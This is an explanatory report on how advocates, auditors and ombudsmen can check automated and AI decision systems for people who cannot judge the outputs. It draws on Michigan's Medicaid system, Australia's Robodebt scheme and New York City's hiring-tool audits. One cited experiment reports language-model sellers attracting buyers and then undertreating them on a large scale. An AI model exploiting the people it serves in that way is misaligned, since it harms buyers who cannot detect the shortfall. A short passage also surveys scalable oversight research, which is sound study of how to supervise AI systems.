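# Can representative intermediaries oversee AI systems for users who cannot judge the outputs?

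## Why a user might need someone else to judge an AI system

A representative intermediary is a person or body that examines an AI system, or contests its outputs, on behalf of non-expert users. These are people who use the system, or are subject to its decisions, and cannot tell whether its output is right. Lawyers, auditors and ombudsmen have long done comparable work on the decisions of doctors, companies and government offices. Whether they can do it for AI systems depends largely on practical matters, such as how many users reach them and how much of the system they can see.

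Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day. In August 2025 she applied for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, under a scheme for disabled adults who work. The state refused her in September. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* reports that the notice cited incorrect income information and stated that Noon was not disabled. When she phoned for help, state workers knew nothing about the scheme. She paid hundreds of dollars for her drugs while she appealed. Anastassia Kolosova, a lawyer at Disability Rights Michigan, worked out that Bridges, the eligibility system that the consulting firm Deloitte operates for the state, had probably not registered Noon's disability and so had applied the wrong income formula.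 Medicaid is supposed to count only half of what some disabled applicants earn. The state approved Noon in January 2026.

Noon could see that the notice was wrong about her disability, but she had no reason to know the income rule that determined whether correcting it would make her eligible. Even Kolosova was inferring the cause from outside, and she could not get a meeting with state officials to confirm it. Michigan says it knows of no systemic problem with disability cases in Bridges, and Deloitte says it found no anomaly that causes routine denials.

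Bridges is a computer system that applies eligibility rules, and nothing in this account involves machine learning. A claimant refused by a trained model is in the same position or a worse one, because there may be no written formula to look up. There are similar reports from outside Michigan. KFF Health News reported that the US Government Accountability Office found that system errors in Texas had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that, according to staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, an automated tool for reviewing claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

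### Outputs that a user cannot check

Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to an existing classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the classification with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good, because everyone knows its characteristics. Clothes are search goods, because the buyer can inspect them in the shop. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city are credence goods. After a repair, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

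AI outputs fall along this range. A draft birthday speech is close to a search good, since the user reads it before giving it. A script that renames a folder of photographs is an experience good. Legal advice, a reading of a scan or a decision on a benefit claim is a credence good for most people who receive one. Some outputs fall between categories. For example, a program may work on every case its user tries and fail on a rare one months later.

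Whether an output can be judged depends on the user as much as on the output. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a patient with medical training may be able to judge a proposed treatment. There is some evidence that sellers respond to such knowledge. In a Swiss study the paper cites, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The difference is consistent with surgeons recommending fewer doubtful operations to people who can question them, but it does not prove fraud, since doctors may simply dislike surgery.

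Users of AI legal advice seldom report checking it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used a chatbot on a real legal problem of their own. Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned independent verification, such as asking a professional, looking up the law or putting the question to a second model. In 30 of the threads, the user showed the advice to other forum members early enough for their comments to affect what the user did. Some people may have checked without saying so, so the remaining 82.7% is an upper limit on unverified use. These users could tell whether the advice sounded like a lawyer's, but judging whether it was correct required the expertise they had gone to the chatbot for.

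Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways the seller of a credence good can exploit a buyer. Undertreatment means supplying a cheap service that does not meet the buyer's need, overtreatment means supplying more than the buyer needs, and overcharging means billing for something the seller never supplied. Verifiability and liability restrain sellers. Verifiability means the buyer can see what the seller did, which is why people advise drivers to ask the mechanic for the replaced part. Liability means the seller is responsible for a service that leaves the problem unsolved.

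*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested liability and verifiability in experimental markets, some with language models as sellers. Each buyer had a large or a small problem with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. A cheap treatment solved only the small problem, and an expensive one solved both. Without liability, human buyers were generally less willing to approach an AI seller. The exception was a market with verifiable treatments in which the models had data from earlier trading between people. There, the models set prices that attracted buyers and then undertreated them on a large scale. In markets where people dealt with people, liability improved efficiency, while verifiability had no effect on it.

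In the laboratory, the rules of the game enforced liability automatically. Elsewhere, somebody has to show that the service failed, and the buyer of a credence good is badly placed to do that. This makes a third party appealing. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes the economist Cathy Wessells as saying that consumers of credence goods generally trust an independent source more than the producer's own claims. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) gives the example of electrical wiring. Homeowners could not tell a safe installation from a fire hazard by looking at the wall, and insurers refused to cover buildings full of untested wiring. In 1894 the insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark let people buy safe products without being able to assess the safety themselves. The precedent is encouraging, with two reservations. A model's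 grade holds only until the developer retrains it, whereas a toaster's design stays certified. The insurers also wanted an accurate test because they would have to pay for the fires, an incentive that whoever judges an AI system may not share.

### Advocates, auditors and ombudsmen

Kolosova acted as an advocate, an intermediary that takes the user's side in a particular dispute or proceeding. An auditor checks a system or company against a stated standard and reports the result. An ombudsman is a neutral body that investigates complaints and usually recommends a remedy but cannot order one. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) lists ombudsmen among the places where a person harmed by an AI system might seek redress, alongside courts, regulators and companies' own complaints departments.

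| | Advocate | Auditor | Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs it | The user, or a charity acting for the user | Usually the company or a regulator; some outside auditors instruct themselves | A complainant, within limits set by law or by an industry scheme |
| What it examines | One decision or dispute | A system or company, against a standard | A complaint and how the organisation handled it |
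| What powers it has | To argue, appeal and request records | Whatever access a contract or law provides; to report | To investigate and, usually, to recommend |
| Whom it answers to | The user, and professional rules | Whoever commissioned the audit | The legislature or scheme that created it |

Of the three, "auditor" covers the widest range of arrangements. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the researcher Deb Raji contrasts audits by a company's own employees or consultants with audits by outsiders such as journalists, academics and civil society groups. Internal audits mostly take place before a system goes into use, focus on the needs of the organisation that will operate it, and are rarely made public. Outside auditors often represent an affected group and have no contract with the company. They also have no right of access and little legal protection, and some companies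 have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits against them. Auditors who represent affected people may therefore have much less access than those who work for the company. Raji proposed a national system for reporting incidents, a board to certify auditors, and access to company data through a regulator.

### The user cannot judge the intermediary either

When one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), the agent may have different interests. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) apply this idea from economics to automated decisions. They treat the organisations that build and use decision systems as imperfect agents of the public. Such an organisation may keep its system secret for a good reason, such as stopping applicants from gaming it, or it may give the same reason to hide bias or careless work. An outsider cannot tell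 which. Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at the pattern of errors, which an organisation can disclose without exposing the system. Large differences in errors between social groups, or errors that run mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure.

An intermediary is another agent whose work the user may be unable to judge. Noon could not assess Bridges, and she was little better able to assess a specialist's account of what had gone wrong with it. Kolosova got the refusal reversed, a result any client can recognise. But when an auditor reports that a system is sound, the user has no such result to observe, so the audit is also a credence good.

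Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own opinions, or with those of others they have already judged this way. A novice has no opinions in the field that are reliable enough for this comparison. Goldman still leaves novices some ways to judge experts. For example, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Similarly, a user who does not understand the model could ask whether an auditor had access to the system, whether it has been right before, and who pays it.

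Payment matters because some parties appear in disputes more often than others. The legal scholar Marc Galanter uses the term "repeat player" for a party that appears in the same kind of dispute many times, such as an insurer or a large company. A one-shotter, such as a tenant facing eviction or Noon with her Medicaid appeal, appears once or rarely. An auditor that hopes to work for the same company next year has a reason to please it, and may never hear from the user.

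### Five steps from a fault to a remedy

For an intermediary to help a user with a faulty output, five things have to happen. The problem has to reach it, it has to get access to the evidence, it has to detect the fault, it has to report honestly, and its report has to change something. If each step has a probability, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that a faulty output ends in a remedy is their product:

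P = reach × access × detection × honest report × effect

Pi and Proctor divide the process differently, into starting a claim, choosing where to bring it, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. Their steps follow the person who complains, and they note that people do not always take them in order. Following the fault through the intermediary makes honest reporting a separate step, which is unnecessary when people pursue their own claims. Under the EU's AI Act, Article 85 allows people to complain to a market surveillance authority, which could widen reach, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, which is a form of access.

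As an invented example, suppose that 30% of faulty outputs reach an intermediary, that it gets adequate access in 60% of those cases, finds the fault in 70% of the cases it can examine, and reports 80% of the faults it finds, and that half of its reports lead to a remedy. Then P = 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0504, or about 5%. About 95% of faults go uncorrected, even though no single rate looks very low.

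| Step | Invented value | P if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.3 | 16.8% |
| Access | 0.6 | 8.4% |
| Detection | 0.7 | 7.2% |
| Honest report | 0.8 | 6.3% |
| Effect | 0.5 | 10.1% |

Doubling reach from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles P, while raising honesty from 0.8 to a perfect 1 increases P by only a quarter. The same percentage improvement in any step has the same effect on P, so the steps with the most room to improve offer the largest gains. With these numbers, making auditors perfectly truthful would raise P less than increasing reach by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, which would bring P to 6.7%. Florida provides an example of limited reach. KFF Health News found that lawyers there could often restore a client's Medicaid by writing to the state agency's general counsel, a route that most residents do not know exists.

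However, changing one step can affect the others. The people who find an intermediary today may be those with the clearest cases. If doubling reach brought in harder cases that lowered detection from 0.7 to 0.5, P would rise to 7.2% instead of 10.1%. A company may also give less access to an auditor known for candour. This dependence makes it risky to multiply figures from separate studies, since a detection rate measured in one setting may not hold for the cases in another.

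The product also covers only one fault at a time, while a single credible report can prevent or repair many. In 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers in Michigan complained to the state that Bridges was putting disabled people into Plan First, a limited programme that covers sexual health and family planning. In January 2025 the state had the software changed so that it considers every other kind of coverage first. Michigan maintains that this did not correct a system error, but the change applied to every later applicant, including those who had never heard of the complaint. If each of 50 people affected by a fault has an independent 5% chance of getting it repaired for everyone, the chance of a repair is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. By contrast, Noon got her coverage, but the cause stayed unexplained, and Kolosova's office was still hearing from two or three people a month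 about refusals under the same scheme. Reports can also act as a deterrent. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories cut their pollution once their auditors had reason to report it truthfully.

Detection may become the hardest step as AI systems improve, because the intermediary may know less than the system it examines. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they study methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise more capable AI systems. Definitions cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show a slight shift in the term's meaning, from making effective use of limited human oversight in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*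 (2026) describes techniques such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power, or debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews other techniques, which split a hard evaluation into parts that people can judge, or supervise the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Most of this research also assumes that the overseer is a developer who can question and retrain the model, whereas Kolosova had a refusal notice and her client's papers.

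## Ombudsmen and complaint bodies: which problems reach them

An ombudsman usually acts on complaints, and most people who suffer a wrong never make one. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. In naming, people tell themselves that an experience has harmed them. In blaming, they decide that somebody is at fault and believe that something could be done about it. In claiming, they take the grievance to whoever they hold responsible and ask for a remedy. If that party refuses, offers less or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute, and an outside body may hear of it.

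Felstiner and colleagues' main example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Until they saw this as a disease, they had nothing to blame on an employer or claim for. The researchers held that most cases drop out at these early stages. They suspected that legal aid and small claims courts might therefore widen the inequalities they were meant to reduce, because they help people who have already recognised an injury and decided to pursue it.

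Errors by AI systems are easy to miss at the naming step, when a person recognizes that they have been harmed. Pi and Proctor give the example of Pittsburgh, which used a predictive policing algorithm from February 2017, though the public did not learn of it until October 2018. They also describe the hiring software of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, which rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each applicant saw only one rejection, which is ordinary in a job search, and the pattern was visible only across all of them. Similarly, a tenant whom a chatbot wrongly tells that she has no case will probably drop the matter and never learn of the mistake, although she would find out if the chatbot gave her the wrong court date and she missed it.

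Even when people notice an error, their complaint may not reach anyone beyond the organisation that runs the system. An Instagram user described a troubling exchange with Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. The association's head of communications accused the user of lying and retracted the accusation only after other users objected.

### From complaint to recommendation

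Most ombudsmen expect people to complain to the organisation first and to come to them if the answer is unsatisfactory. Staff then check that the complaint falls within the ombudsman's remit, ask the organisation for its records and account of events, and try to settle the matter. If they find fault, they recommend a remedy such as an apology, a payment or a new decision. The organisation can refuse, though the ombudsman may then publish a critical report. Complaining to an ombudsman is cheaper and faster than going to court. Pi and Proctor cite European surveys in which many consumers were reluctant to sue however much they had lost, especially those who were older, less educated or living alone.

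Many ombudsmen can also open an inquiry on their own initiative, which Australians call an own motion investigation. In principle this avoids the naming problem, since an ombudsman could examine a system nobody has complained about, but a series of complaints often prompts the inquiry, as happened with Robodebt.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefit people could receive depended on what they earned each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department inferred those earnings by taking a person's annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the fortnights of the year. It then compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department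 asked the person to explain the discrepancy and demanded repayment unless they disproved it.

In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is A$26,000. If the tax record shows it as earned over the whole year, the average is A$1,000 a fortnight, and she wrongly appears to have left A$1,000 unreported in each fortnight on benefits. The calculation is sound only for people with steady earnings, and many people who claim unemployment benefit have had irregular earnings.

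The system also made it easy for people to confirm a false debt. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, describes a security guard, Mr S, whose shifts changed from week to week. The website showed him his income for the year and asked him to confirm it. He did, because the figure was right, but he could not tell from the question that the department would average it and bill him for A$3,777.43. When he later supplied details of his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

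Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The department planned some 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. It saved labour partly by no longer using its legal power to get pay records from employers, which left people to find the records themselves. Debts could go back to 2010–11, but the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, and some employers had since closed.

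In 2016 the department sent debt notices under the automated system to 126,571 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Australia's federal government, received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. That is about one complaint for every 380 notices, though the two periods only partly overlap and people could also complain elsewhere. The complaints were still enough to prompt the Ombudsman to investigate.

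In his April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the department's letters, its website and its treatment of vulnerable people. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. That qualification mattered because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown what people earned each fortnight.

About 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to owe nothing after explaining the discrepancy. Critics called this an error rate, but Glenn reasonably objected that a letter asking about a discrepancy is not yet a debt. The figure also omits errors in debts raised against people who never replied. The department admitted it had not modelled how many debts it was overstating. Glenn suggested it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not answered the first letter.

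The report did not say whether averaging was lawful. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that a draft had raised the question but the final version left it out. Glenn later testified that he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal.

### What the departments kept from the Ombudsman

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that two departments had worked to deceive the Ombudsman. One of them, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 it had received legal advice that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. Officials eventually gave the Ombudsman this advice along with newer, more favourable advice, and said the scheme had changed in between. The Royal Commission found that it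 had not. The officials withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that their claim was false.

Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman, first saw some of the missing documents when she gave evidence. The New Daily (2023) reports that they included emails warning that the scheme might be illegal. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer the case to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

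The Ombudsman's office had stronger powers than it used. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains that the office can ask for documents or issue a formal notice requiring them, and that only the notice carries a penalty. The office chose to ask because it assumed public servants would answer in good faith. In the report, Glenn thanked the department for its cooperation.

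The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). When charities or journalists criticised the scheme, its supporters could point to the report. The product of five probabilities leaves out this kind of harm, because it assumes that a failed inquiry has no effect. A mistaken all-clear can be worse than no inquiry, because it makes other people less likely to pursue the fault. In an April 2019 follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations, although the department was still averaging incomes.

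### The tribunal and the test case

A tribunal member had already ruled against the method when Glenn's report came out. Terry Carney, an emeritus professor at the University of Sydney, sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to individual government decisions. He ruled against the government on Robodebt five times. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, dates the first ruling to 8 March 2017, a month before the report.

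The department did not appeal. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the case and its outcome public. By not appealing, the department could accept defeat in a single case and go on averaging everyone else's income. Organisations that are often in litigation can use this approach to avoid a precedent. Knowledge of the rulings did not spread far inside the department either. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key one, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney testified that he lost his place on the tribunal after his five decisions (The New Daily, 2024).

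A legal aid case ended the method. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of an alleged debt of A$2,754 in January 2019, when the department took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Pro Bono Australia reports that the department had sent its letters to an old address. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case to the Federal Court. The department then recalculated the debt, found that she had been overpaid by A$1.48, and cancelled it. Riley notes in *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* that the department had already cancelled the debt in another of Victoria Legal Aid's test cases.

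Amato's case continued after the debt was cancelled. On 19 November 2019, a week after her lawyers filed their submissions, news broke that the department would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Six days later, Victoria Legal Aid reports, the government conceded that key elements of the process were unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) records the court orders of 27 November, to which both sides agreed. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. Between 2016 and 2019 it had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

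Amato's lawyers could show what was wrong from how the department had calculated her debt, without needing the internal legal advice that the Ombudsman never saw in full, and their case was before a court that could rule on the law. But the Ombudsman reported within months of the first wave of complaints, more than two and a half years before the court orders. An ombudsman that had the documents and was willing to publish its doubts might have spared many people a debt.

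The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman and empowering the Ombudsman's staff to search departments' computer systems directly. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier social security rulings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Direct access would make documents harder to hide, but it would not have obliged Glenn to publish the passage about legality.

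### Why reversal rates mislead

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a different approach to disputes between users and online platforms, many of which concern automated decisions. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user what it has done and why, which covers much of the naming step. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to any suitable out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. Its decision therefore helps the user only if the platform complies, so any count of reversals should also show how many the platform carried out. Article 21 does not cover wrong answers from a chatbot, which arrive without any notice that something has gone wrong.

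If such a body overturns half of the decisions it reviews, the platform's error rate across all its decisions could still be almost anything, because the body sees only the decisions that somebody chose to contest. Two invented platforms illustrate this, assuming that the body always judges correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 (1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
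| Wrong decisions that users contest | 100 | 100 |
| Correct decisions that users contest | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its users contest only 1% of them, against 10% on Platform A. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that users contest, and *c* the share of correct ones that they contest, then

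reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

A published reversal rate gives one equation with three unknowns. The number of decisions the platform made and the number of disputes the body received together give a second equation, but two equations are not enough to solve for all three unknowns.

The organisation can also change the mix of cases. If it concedes early whenever the user is plainly right, as the Australian department did with the debts in both test cases, the remaining cases are weaker and its reversal rate falls, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. If a body finds for the user whenever the platform sends no evidence, some reversals will reflect the platform's failure to respond.

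The complaints in Glenn's report have the same limitation. He described five people, including Mr S, whose debts fell sharply or disappeared on review. Their cases were good evidence of how averaging went wrong, for which one well-documented case can be enough, but they could not show how often, because he had chosen them from people who complained. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* notes that even surveys cannot record injuries that people have not perceived. Felstiner and colleagues suggested looking at records instead. For example, a researcher could find house buyers with unfair loans by reading their contracts, whether or not the buyers knew the loans were unfair. For an automated system, the equivalent is to check a random sample of its decisions, as Glenn advised the department to do.

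Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has its own complaint body, the Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's content decisions. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written by a founding member of the board, proposes it as a model for AI companies. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. One ruling required Meta to restore an anti-scam video posted by the Taiwanese authorities. This arrangement corrects single errors more reliably than the rules that cause them. Meta is also the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

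### When the documents do not exist

In Robodebt, officials withheld the crucial documents. An ombudsman may also face a cooperative organisation that never wrote down what the ombudsman needs to know. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) explored this possibility in a Dutch city that publishes an algorithm register, an online list of the algorithms it uses. They studied the entry for Avola, a program that applies welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits.

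The eight participants were four city employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two members of civil society organisations. Six of them drew maps of the people, documents and complaint channels around Avola. The research team combined the maps and used a method from safety engineering to work out how the arrangements could fail.

In one of the resulting scenarios, a resident is refused benefits, cannot resolve the matter through the city's complaints procedure and turns to the ombudsman. The ombudsman asks how the program puts the law into practice. The city hands over its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which mentions "legal tests" before the program went into use but does not describe them. The ombudsman cannot tell whether the program applies the law correctly and so cannot give the resident a proper answer. The study mapped this scenario with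 participants' help and did not observe it happening, but the gap in the paperwork is real. The team read the assessment and found that, under the question of how the city measured Avola's errors, the answer was that they were too marginal to quantify. The team found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

de Troya and colleagues describe another scenario that bears on the naming problem. If the city deals with complaints one at a time and never analyses them together, it may correct each refusal without noticing that they share a cause. An ombudsman who sees many complaints is well placed to spot this, but only if enough of them arrive.

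The two participants from the ombudsman's office added the least to the maps. They said their work was about how a decision affects a person, and they were less interested in how the system works. That approach works well for a complaint about a rude official or a lost file, but less well for a fault like averaging, where the person affected could describe the effect but the cause lay in the calculation.

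### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed an AI ombudsman for the UK. Pi and Proctor support the idea and say the office would help people resolve complaints about AI, direct them to the right regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. In their view, existing ombudsmen could hire AI specialists, or a new AI ombudsman could work alongside the ombudsmen and regulators for each sector.

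A benefits ombudsman with a few technical staff would know the benefit rules, but similar faults in banking or housing would go to other offices, and perhaps no one would connect them. A single AI ombudsman could connect them, but people would first have to know that AI had made the decision, and often they do not. It would also add another office to a system of redress that Pi and Proctor already describe as fragmented and confusing. The first design seems safer for individual complaints, provided that the existing offices pool what they learn, because someone refused a benefit can complain without having to work out what produced the refusal.

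Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, raised a different objection when parliament was considering stronger powers for the Commonwealth Ombudsman. It told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that the office could not adjudicate complaints, so it depended on its own toughness and on agencies' willingness to change their minds. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the bill was part of a wider reform that also replaced the tribunal. His reply suggests that an AI ombudsman should be judged together with the courts and tribunals around it. An office that can only recommend is more useful if it can refer a doubtful legal question to someone who can decide it, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman could have done in 2017.

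An office that waits for complaints will also miss the faults that nobody notices. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board argues in Just Security that a body which responds only to individual cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI, and wants such bodies to have the mandate and money to look for risks in advance. The Royal Commission suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated government decisions, including their technical aspects and fairness. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026).

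A problem can reach an ombudsman without a complaint when someone has a duty to report it. In 2020, for example, Finland's National Bureau of Investigation used facial recognition software from Clearview AI to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper limits on how long the data could be stored or who could receive it. Pi and Proctor recount that the police reported a data breach to the Data Protection Ombudsman in 2021. The ombudsman, who unlike most ombudsmen can issue orders, required that the victims be told and the data erased. The people in the photographs had not complained, and probably could not have known they had reason to.

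## What auditors of AI systems are allowed to examine

An auditor can examine a system before anyone complains about it, and so can find faults that never reach an ombudsman. But auditors can find faults only in what they are allowed to examine, which the law or contract behind the audit usually sets in advance. New York City has the longest record with compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, applies to software that screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses this software must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

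The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an independent auditor to have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and to have no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or the vendor. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

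The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has a rule of thumb for such figures called the four-fifths rule. It generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method is harming a group. A ratio of 0.60 would therefore invite investigation but would not prove unlawful discrimination.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. One worked example in the city's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap. An employer with these results could publish them, keep using the tool and still comply with the law.

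To calculate impact ratios, an auditor needs a table of applicants with their sex, race and result. It does not need the model, the training data or the job requirements. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. A bias audit can therefore show that two groups fare differently, but not why. It also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and even a tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. Nor does the audit report errors such as rejecting an applicant because the software misread her CV.

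### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. The other gives the interview 40% and the score and the work sample 30% each. The law covers only the first employer, and applicants cannot see the weights.

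Wright and colleagues examined the effect of this discretion about five months after the law came into force. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rule, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them somewhere the students did not look. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it means that outsiders can count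 only the employers that comply.

Employers with bad audit results have good reason not to publish them. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit could help somebody bring one. This may be why nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. Like the reversal rates of complaint bodies, these ratios come from a self-selected sample.

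### What the published audits contain

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools for particular positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

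In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that nearly all individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. The city's rule gives an example for a selection tool that lists 23 ratios, three of which equal 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, then 1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or about 56%, of audits would include at least one low ratio. All the low ratios in the study involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

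Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Some demographic information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several of them the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number known to have applied from it, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies between

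*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

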